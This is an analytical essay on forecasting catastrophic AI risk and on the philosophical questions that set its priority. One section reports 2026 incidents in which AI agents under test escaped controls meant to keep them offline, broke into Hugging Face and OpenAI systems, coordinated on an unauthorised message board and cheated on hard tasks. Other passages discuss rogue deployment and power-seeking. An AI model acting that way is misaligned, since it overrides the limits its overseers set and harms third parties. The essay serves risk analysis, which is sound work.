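The concerned group would learn most from news about alignment. A theoretical solution would cut its median estimate from 25% to 2%, but would not change the median sceptic's estimate. Sceptics wanted to know whether anyone could build something lethal enough to kill everybody, and whether AI systems would grab power. Each group would also learn a lot if the people it trusts changed their minds, since those people would presumably have a reason.

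Growth of 4% a year scored nothing because many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and because the United States had grown that fast in the late 1990s without advanced AI. For the concerned group, the highest-scoring question, at 8.93%, was whether the world economy would grow by 15% in a single year by 2070. The answer may not be known until then, which is too late for most people to wait before forming a view.

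With only 11 people in each group, most of the ranking is fragile. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the same participants, the concerned group's top questions mostly stayed near the top, but much of the sceptics' ranking looked random.

### Why one answer closes so little of the gap

The question about copying and shutdown would reduce disagreement the most. The institute paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, and one of the question's two versions ranked first for 49 of the 121 pairs. For a typical pair, though, it would close only about 5% of the disagreement.

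That pair was Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. Yael would go up to 30.5% if METR made the finding and down to 19.4% if it didn't. Blake would hardly move. So a "yes" would widen the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 30.3, and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. Combining their odds gives "yes" a 22% chance, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points. (Rosenberg and colleagues put the narrowing at 1.2 points instead of 1.0, apparently because they applied the percentage from the logarithmic measure to the original gap.)

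Yael expects no narrowing. She gives "yes" a 31.5% chance, and with that weight the average gap is still 22.7 points, because a coherent person can't expect their own estimate to fall. The expected narrowing comes entirely from Blake's lower probability for "yes".

The same arithmetic explains why news that would reassure the concerned group can look divisive. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, much closer to the sceptics'. But sceptics think this is very unlikely, and if it doesn't happen, the concerned group should become more worried. The typical pair would therefore expect to end up about 10% further apart.

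The answer to one question could end a disagreement between 20% and 0.12% only if both sides agreed on the risk after a "yes" and after a "no". If they agreed on 50% after a "yes" and almost zero after a "no", the concerned person would have to give "yes" a 40% chance and the sceptic about 0.24%. People who read the same news rarely differ that much about something only a few years away. When they do, as with the shorter version of the METR question (40% against 1%), they usually also disagree about what the event would mean.

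McCaslin and colleagues found some evidence that several warning signs together could change minds more than one alone. They asked seven sceptical superforecasters how likely extinction would be under every combination of four possible signs. The group's average probability of extinction started at 0.94%. If all four signs appeared, which the sceptics thought unlikely, it would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%. If none appeared, it would fall to roughly a third of its starting value.

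### Asking experts for better questions

Those warning signs came from a project that tried to find informative questions systematically. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by 2030 and would raise this probability a lot, and asked the same for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how the final probability changes depending on whether an event happens.

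The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these quick answers, along with other criteria, to choose a shorter list for careful forecasts. Eleven concerned experts answered some of the same questions. These are the average shares of the maximum value:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.34% | Not asked |
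| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level germs will soon be cheap and practical to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
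| By 2070, no artificial general intelligence passes tests of alignment | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2040, machines match human intelligence (an existing Metaculus question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The popular questions were more often about how fast AI will advance. Harm was the subject of 7% of the platforms' AI questions, compared with 20% of the interview questions.

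That comparison used only the superforecasters' answers. The experts ranked the Metaculus question about human-level machines above all but two of the interview questions they saw, so the advantage may not hold for people who are already worried. Single respondents also had a large influence on the scores. One superforecaster thought there was a 0.5% chance that AI would cut people off from money and voting, and would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That answer accounts for nearly 90% of the question's score. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

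The project also showed how hard it is to guess what would persuade someone else. Five people who knew the concerned experts well tried to predict which questions those experts would find informative. For the questions resolving by 2030, their rankings were roughly the reverse of the experts' own.

### Pace or effects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) suggests that disagreement about the economy is not mainly about how fast AI will improve, which weakens the case for the popular questions' emphasis on speed. Economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast growth and jobs in each case.

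This design can separate disagreement about the pace of AI progress from disagreement about its effects. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 6% growth, while another gives it 20% and expects 3%. Both expect 2% growth otherwise, so their overall forecasts are 3.6% and 2.2%. If the second economist adopted the first one's 40% chance, the lower forecast would rise to only 2.4%, whereas adopting the 6% growth estimate instead would raise it to 2.8%.

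In the actual survey answers, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, not because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Economists on average gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance. Even with rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, they expected economic growth of only about 3.5% a year by 2050. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing about half of the drop. If they are right, the 4% growth question probably won't detect powerful AI.

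The survey did not ask about catastrophe, but the 2023 project supports the same conclusion. Both of its groups thought AI would very probably surpass humans at most mental work by 2100, yet their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than 100. Evidence about what capable systems do and how people respond should therefore matter more to that dispute than another record test score.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

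Pace still matters to people who expect AI to automate its own research, since this automation could leave little time to correct mistakes. Participants in the 2023 project estimated the probability that the computing power needed for the best result on a leading test would fall a hundredfold within a single month. The median sceptic gave this 2% and the median concerned participant about 15%, and nearly everyone agreed that such a fall would be a bad sign.

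Progress since then has been fast, but nothing like that. In late 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Panel expected AI to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had together solved three. The later report from Anthropic and METR that the pace of overall progress had roughly doubled is stronger evidence of acceleration, though a one-off gain could also explain the doubling.

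### The intrusions of 2026

A series of break-ins by AI agents provides the best new evidence about whether capable systems stay within the limits people set. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

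METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated independently. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, not one or two as people had first believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, looking for ways to beat the test.

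Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic also had incidents, which they traced to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had worked around their restrictions. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

To people who are worried, the incident looks like the behaviour they predicted. Nobody told the agents to attack another company, but access and coordination helped them with their task, so they sought both. The incident also undermines the hope that ordinary training reliably teaches capable systems to respect boundaries. One of the investigators called it a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

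A sceptic can answer that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies partly blamed tasks that were so hard, or even impossible, that they led the models to cheat. A system that cheats at one task may have no aim beyond it. This is a fair point about long-term goals, which the intrusions barely test. It is less reassuring about control, because a system can do serious damage while pursuing a short-term goal.

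### Have any of the 2023 questions resolved?

Before the July attack, METR came close to the finding that the 2023 participants had discussed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

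That is not yet enough for a "yes", which requires an evaluator to conclude that AI can plan its own replication effectively, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. "Plausibly" and "minimal" fall short of this. The July attack is evidence that agents can gain access to other people's computers, but a "yes" also requires them to plan their replication and avoid shutdown. Still, with more than four years left, the sceptics' median of 1% now looks much too low.

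The median sceptic put the probability of catastrophe at 1% after a "yes" and 0.1% after a "no". A sceptic with those views who now gives "yes" a 30% chance should estimate the risk at 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.1%, or 0.37%, more than three times the original estimate. The median concerned participant gave 25% after a "yes" and about 23% after a "no", so even a certain "yes" would barely raise that estimate. The intrusions should therefore have changed sceptics' probabilities by a larger factor than concerned participants', but left most of the gap between the two groups.

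The question about a developer disabling an AI is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents hacked and got around a developer's restrictions, both of which are on the question's list of power-seeking behaviours, but the developer must also try to disable or destroy the system. OpenAI said in September that it would pause training of its most advanced models because of safety concerns, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. A pause in training is not clearly an attempt to disable the model that misbehaved. Rosenberg and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem, because worried people tend to imagine a dramatic "yes" while sceptics imagine one that barely meets the criteria.

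### How hard would it be to overpower people?

None of these break-ins came close to disempowering anybody, and the evidence about disempowerment has changed least. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of possible AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette that the best models are now far better than humans at persistent cyberattacks and finding security flaws. He was much less sure about biological and chemical weapons, because researchers publish less about them and no major incident has occurred, though he mentioned an attack in India in which people had consulted AI models about making poisons such as ricin.

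Casper thinks companies can make a model quite secure against misuse if they control all access to it and use every available safeguard. But models that anyone can download are about six months behind the best closed ones, and he says people have already posted some 15,000 versions with the safeguards removed. If he is right, the next few years will show what happens when dangerous abilities become widely available.

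His study counts an event as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The 2023 participants considered a far worse sequence, in which AI kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, and then kills at least 100,000 or does $10 billion within three years. Even that sequence would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 1.3%. Sceptics who rely on the difficulty of killing everyone would learn more from progress in biology. The eight superforecasters who rated the conditional-tree questions gave a 39% chance that experts would consider extinction-level germs nearly practical by 2030. If experts did, these forecasters' estimates of extinction would almost double on average.

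### How have people responded?

Sceptics also expect society to notice and contain dangers, but the record of 2026 is mixed. OpenAI admitted that warning signs in the weeks before the attack could have led it to act sooner, Tom's Guide reports. Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts for similar incidents and found three. It missed a fourth, from January, because it had relied on an AI to search, according to ITPro. If companies overlook break-ins by agents that make little effort to hide, they would probably struggle to catch agents that try to hide.

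On the other side, OpenAI let outsiders investigate, published its own account and announced the pause. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for slower development. This is roughly what sceptics predicted, a correction after a failure that did limited harm. Whether the correction lasts will be more informative than the announcements. In the 2023 project, an enforced international pause of at least six months would have cut the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 9%, but a voluntary pause by one company doesn't meet that condition.

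### Has anyone changed their mind?

The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-ups show movement, though mostly on how important AI will be. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 people who responded both times. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them roughly halved. About three quarters of the participants moved by no more than one point.

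People can expect a larger impact without expecting a catastrophe, and the survey ended before the July attack. The evidence on extinction itself is older and more limited. Seven of the superforecasters in the conditional trees project estimated the risk in July 2023 and again in early 2024. One went from 0.1% to 0.4%, another went from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five didn't change their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the two were reacting to events or to having thought through sixteen possible futures.

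## Which conceptual questions decide how much priority AI risk deserves?

New evidence can change a person's probability of catastrophe, but that probability alone does not determine how much to do about the risk. Two people can agree that the probability is 5% and still disagree about whether spending on AI safety achieves anything, or about how bad it would be if there were no future generations. Some of these disagreements are philosophical, and test results or accidents will not resolve them.

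### From a probability to a priority

One way to compare AI risk with other problems is to estimate how much good an effort does for its cost:

priority = chance of the catastrophe × size of the loss × share of the risk that the effort removes ÷ cost

About 8 billion people are alive. If the catastrophe would kill them all, a 0.12% chance of it means 9.6 million expected deaths (the probability times the number who would die), and a 20% chance means 1.6 billion. Suppose a $10 billion programme would remove 1% of the risk:

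| Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 9.6 million | 96,000 | $104,000 |
| 2.5% | 200 million | 2 million | $5,000 |
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 16 million | $625 |

US government agencies typically value preventing a death at about $10 million, so by their standard the programme is well worth its cost in every row. A charitable donor has cheaper ways to save lives. If malaria charities save a life for $5,000, close to the estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell, the donor should prefer them at 0.12% and the AI programme at 20%. The two options are equally good at 2.5%.

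That line depends on the invented assumption that the programme removes 1% of the risk. If it removed only 0.1%, the line would move to 25%, and malaria charities would be the better choice even if the probability of catastrophe were 20%. The size of this reduction matters as much as the disputed probabilities, but one participant in an online discussion, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, knew of no detailed model of how much any effort changes the risk of extinction.

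*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the $10 million figure to the United States. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. By the same reasoning, spending 1% of one year's GDP, about $850 per person, is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk by at least 0.0085 percentage points. The spending would have to eliminate 7% of a 0.12% risk to meet that threshold, but only 0.04% of a 20% risk.

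Jones's full model recommends much more, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years at its central values. This is hard to accept because ten years at that rate would cost about 1.6 years of income, while Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at only 0.6 of a year's income. The model apparently compares the benefit of ten years of protection with the cost of only one year, so large spending would be justified only if the risk were higher or the methods more effective than the model assumes.

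In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster within a decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They rely on probabilities from Toby Ord, including 10% for AI over a century. Replacing that 10% with 0.12% lowers the total only to a little under 0.5%. A government would still have good reason to prepare for catastrophes, but AI would fall from first to last among the three.

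### Precedents and long arguments

The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 project started from different precedents, and neither precedent gives a clear probability. No new technology has ever wiped out humanity. If there have been 50 comparable technologies, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, gives the next one a 1 in 52 chance, or about 2%. The rule would give 0.12% only after more than 800 such technologies without an extinction. A sceptic can fairly say that the rule overstates the risk, because it initially treats every probability as equally likely. But then the 0.12% also depends on a judgement about what AI can do.

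Humans have also survived for some 3,000 centuries, which suggests an extinction risk of about 0.03% per century, but for nearly all of that time, no technology could have killed everyone.

The comparison with a more capable species is also imperfect. Humans wiped out many large mammals, but rats and crows do well around us. Mammoths also couldn't influence how humans developed, as people can with AI. And the comparison only applies if AI systems will compete with people for control, which is what the theoretical argument has to establish.

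So both sides need some theory and must decide how far to trust it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that academic philosophy is full of arguments with plausible premises that convince their authors but never win general acceptance in the field. That is a good reason to put less trust in a long argument, but trust has to fall very low to change the donor's choice. If someone would put the risk at 30% if the case for concern is sound and 0.1% if it is not, their overall estimate stays below the 2.5% line only if they give the case less than about an 8% chance of being sound.

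The answer can therefore change where AI ranks among other problems, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

### Would a capable agent seek power?

Much of the theory of AI risk rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and survival help with almost any goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that having something would be useful from the claim that pursuing it would be rational, which people often confuse. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow does not try to become one, because it would take too much time and the risk of failure is too high.

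Gallow then works out what a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires would tend to choose. It would lean towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or technology. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

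Even an agent that wants power may not want enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says he could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI that cares slightly too much about green tea is misaligned but threatens nobody. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power without destroying every rival.

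Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It said no and gave sensible reasons, but an AI can give the right answer without acting on it. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have explained why breaking in was wrong.

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the default. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that considers the different ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes. If being switched off is one outcome and staying on leads to three others, the best reward lands on "off" in only a quarter of the shuffles, so most versions of the agent avoid being switched off. Thorstad replies by replacing "off" with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. Most shuffles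 then favour counting sheep. Either this change would make AI safe, or we learn little about what a trained system will want by counting outcomes. The second seems right, since developers don't assign goals by shuffling them, and someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street does not become more dangerous because there are many crimes they could commit instead.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. But it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with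 the other nine equally likely. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest will take the first option. An agent that wants only one outcome will take the second, because that gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%.

Near-total control is different because it lets an agent achieve almost anything it might want. Tarsney concludes that such control would tempt most agents that had a good chance of getting it, unless their goals were already well satisfied or the attempt had serious downsides. His result predicts much less in a world of many competing powers.

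The critics have shown that catastrophe does not follow from intelligence and rationality alone. But AI systems could still learn dangerous goals in training, so the dispute is now about what training produces and what opportunities people give these systems. Carlsmith assigned 40% to the premise about how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power in unintended ways. Halving that figure would lower his total from 5.1% to 2.6%, which would change how much effort is reasonable more than how AI risk ranks against other problems. Replacing it with Thorstad's 0.1% would lower the total to 0.013%, and AI takeover would then rank far lower. People could still use AI to build weapons, because that danger doesn't depend on the AI having goals of its own. Both dangers matter for people now alive because either could kill them.

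### Moving towards people who disagree

Two friends who are usually equally reliable split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. The philosopher David Christensen uses this case to argue that both should become much less confident in their answers. Adam Elga similarly argues for giving equal weight to the opinion of anyone you had considered just as likely to be right. Philosophers call this family of views conciliationism. Thomas Kelly replies that it neglects the original evidence. If one friend calculated correctly and the other slipped, he argues, the evidence supports the correct answer, and the friend who gave it need not lose as much confidence.

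Conciliationism leaves a lot undecided when applied to AI. If someone at 20% and someone at 0.12% both adopt the average of their probabilities, they end up at 10%. If they use the geometric mean of their odds, they end up at 1.7%. These results fall on opposite sides of the donor's 2.5% threshold, so either person's ranking may depend on the method of averaging.

Elga allows an exception for wide disputes such as the one over abortion, where the two sides disagree about so many related matters that neither considers the other equally likely to be right. The AI groups could claim the same exception, since they also disagree about how to weigh theories against precedents. But anyone can use this exception to dismiss critics just for disagreeing.

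Kelly is right that good reasoning should count for something, but his reply doesn't help people who can't tell which of them has reasoned well. Neither AI group has a record of forecasting catastrophes that would show which is the better judge, so it seems reasonable for both to move somewhat towards each other. Averaging their probabilities would change the sceptics' estimate by the larger factor, while averaging their odds would change both estimates by about the same factor. The result matters whether or not future people count morally.

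### Will there be a long future to lose?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. On a total view of ethics, adding happy lives makes the world better, so those missing lives count in full. On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist matters, so never being born doesn't count as a harm.

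For the donor who puts the probability at 0.12%, the AI programme would match the malaria charities only if the loss were about 21 times as large, at 167 billion lives instead of 8 billion. The additional lives equal roughly 12 centuries of births at today's rate. If humanity would otherwise last that long, someone who counts those lives fully could rank AI above malaria even with a sceptic's probability.

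Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that people who think the world is very dangerous can't assume this. Suppose every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity can then expect another (1 − r)/r centuries, which is 999 if the risk is 0.1% but 4 if it is 20%.

Now suppose an effort removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of survival rises by f × r, and survival secures this century and the expected later ones, worth v/r in total. So the value of the effort is

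f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving a 20% risk is worth no more than halving a 2% risk, because a more dangerous world also has a shorter expected future to protect. But removing one percentage point of risk is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a related effect in economics, in which a higher risk of extinction makes societies less patient and so weakens their incentive to prevent it.

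The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will lower the risk that much soon, but he sets aside the possibility that AI itself could.

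The priority of AI risk depends heavily on whether existential risk will fall after this century. In the comments on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader argues that technology could protect people against pandemics and that well-behaved AI could block dangerous AI and enforce treaties. The reader adds that expecting a long future doesn't require certainty about any of this. If there is a 50% chance that the risk drops to 0.01% per century after this one, and it otherwise stays at 20%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 100 centuries. If the chance of that drop is only 1%, the same reduction is worth about two centuries. If the risk is certain to stay at 20%, it is worth a tenth of a century.

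This reply is convincing against the assumption that risk stays high forever, since that assumption requires great confidence that safety never comes. But the calculation assumes that reducing today's risk helps equally in both kinds of world. Another commenter warns that the worlds where risk is high now may mostly be the ones where it stays high, which would make the gain smaller.

Natural dangers matter little here. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that humanity could probably expect to last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers.

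Counting future people can make AI risk a higher priority than malaria or poverty, because it greatly increases the loss from extinction. It has much less effect on the choice between AI risk and engineered pandemics, unless one of them is more likely to kill everyone or AI is more likely to bring lasting safety if it goes well.

### If only people alive now count

Leaving out future generations does not simply make AI risk less important. It can also reverse the case for a long pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that didn't kill them would cure ageing and give them 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately gives a longer life expectancy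 than never launching it whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is not a sensible level of risk to accept. It comes from comparing only "now" with "never", and from treating a small chance of an enormously long life as better than the certainty of a normal one. Many people would refuse surgery on those terms. When Bostrom allows for safety improving with time, he finds that waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years. If future generations count too, much longer delays can be worthwhile, because a century's delay uses up little of a future of millions of years.

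Bostrom's assumptions make safety research more valuable to people now alive. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% would add 4 years to the average person's life expectancy if surviving AI meant 40 more years of life, but 140 years if it meant 1,400. So the person-affecting view supports a large effort to make AI safe, but gives less support to a long pause in its development. The cure for ageing is also a forecast without a track record, and it should be held to the same standard of evidence as the danger.

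### Very small chances of very large losses

A 0.12% risk is small, but it is close to an American's chance of dying in a car accident over a decade, and people don't generally consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 project called their own forecasts worryingly high.

The chance that one person's contribution prevents the catastrophe is far smaller than the risk itself. If $10 billion removes 1% of a 0.12% risk, a $1,000 donation has about a 1 in 830 billion chance of making the difference. If the risk is 20%, the chance is 1 in 5 billion. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, a donation at the 0.12% risk saves about a hundredth of a life in expectation. A chance that small can dominate a decision only if the loss includes an enormous number of future people.

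In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently large benefit is better than any ordinary good. Although it sounds absurd, because a stranger could then get your wallet by promising to save enough people, it's hard to reject without rejecting something that seems obvious. A 99% chance of saving 10,000 people looks better than saving 1,000 for certain. Multiplying the lives by ten again, while reducing the chance by another 1% of its current value, looks better still. After 2,000 such steps the chance is about 1 in 500 million, and anyone who accepted every step must prefer that gamble to saving 1,000 people for certain.

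Some philosophers would ignore chances below a certain threshold. That rule works poorly for shared efforts, since ten million donors could each ignore their own 1 in 830 billion chance of saving everyone, although their combined chance is 1 in 83,000. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues instead that any chance of creating infinite value in the far future outweighs everything else. But a child saved from malaria might also grow up to help create infinite value. Donating to prevent malaria and donating to protect the far future would then both have infinite expected value, so the argument would not rank them.

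The case for protecting a long future may not depend on a tiny chance that humanity has one. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. His view concerns how long the future might be, but not the small chance that a particular donation protects it.

The answer can decide whether an individual donor who counts future people ranks AI safety above malaria. Governments can mostly avoid the problem, because their programmes are large enough to change the risk by more than a tiny amount. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government which gave overwhelming weight to future generations would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis of the danger to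 people alive now. They would add spending for the far future, such as refuges to help civilisation recover, only where citizens are willing to pay for it.
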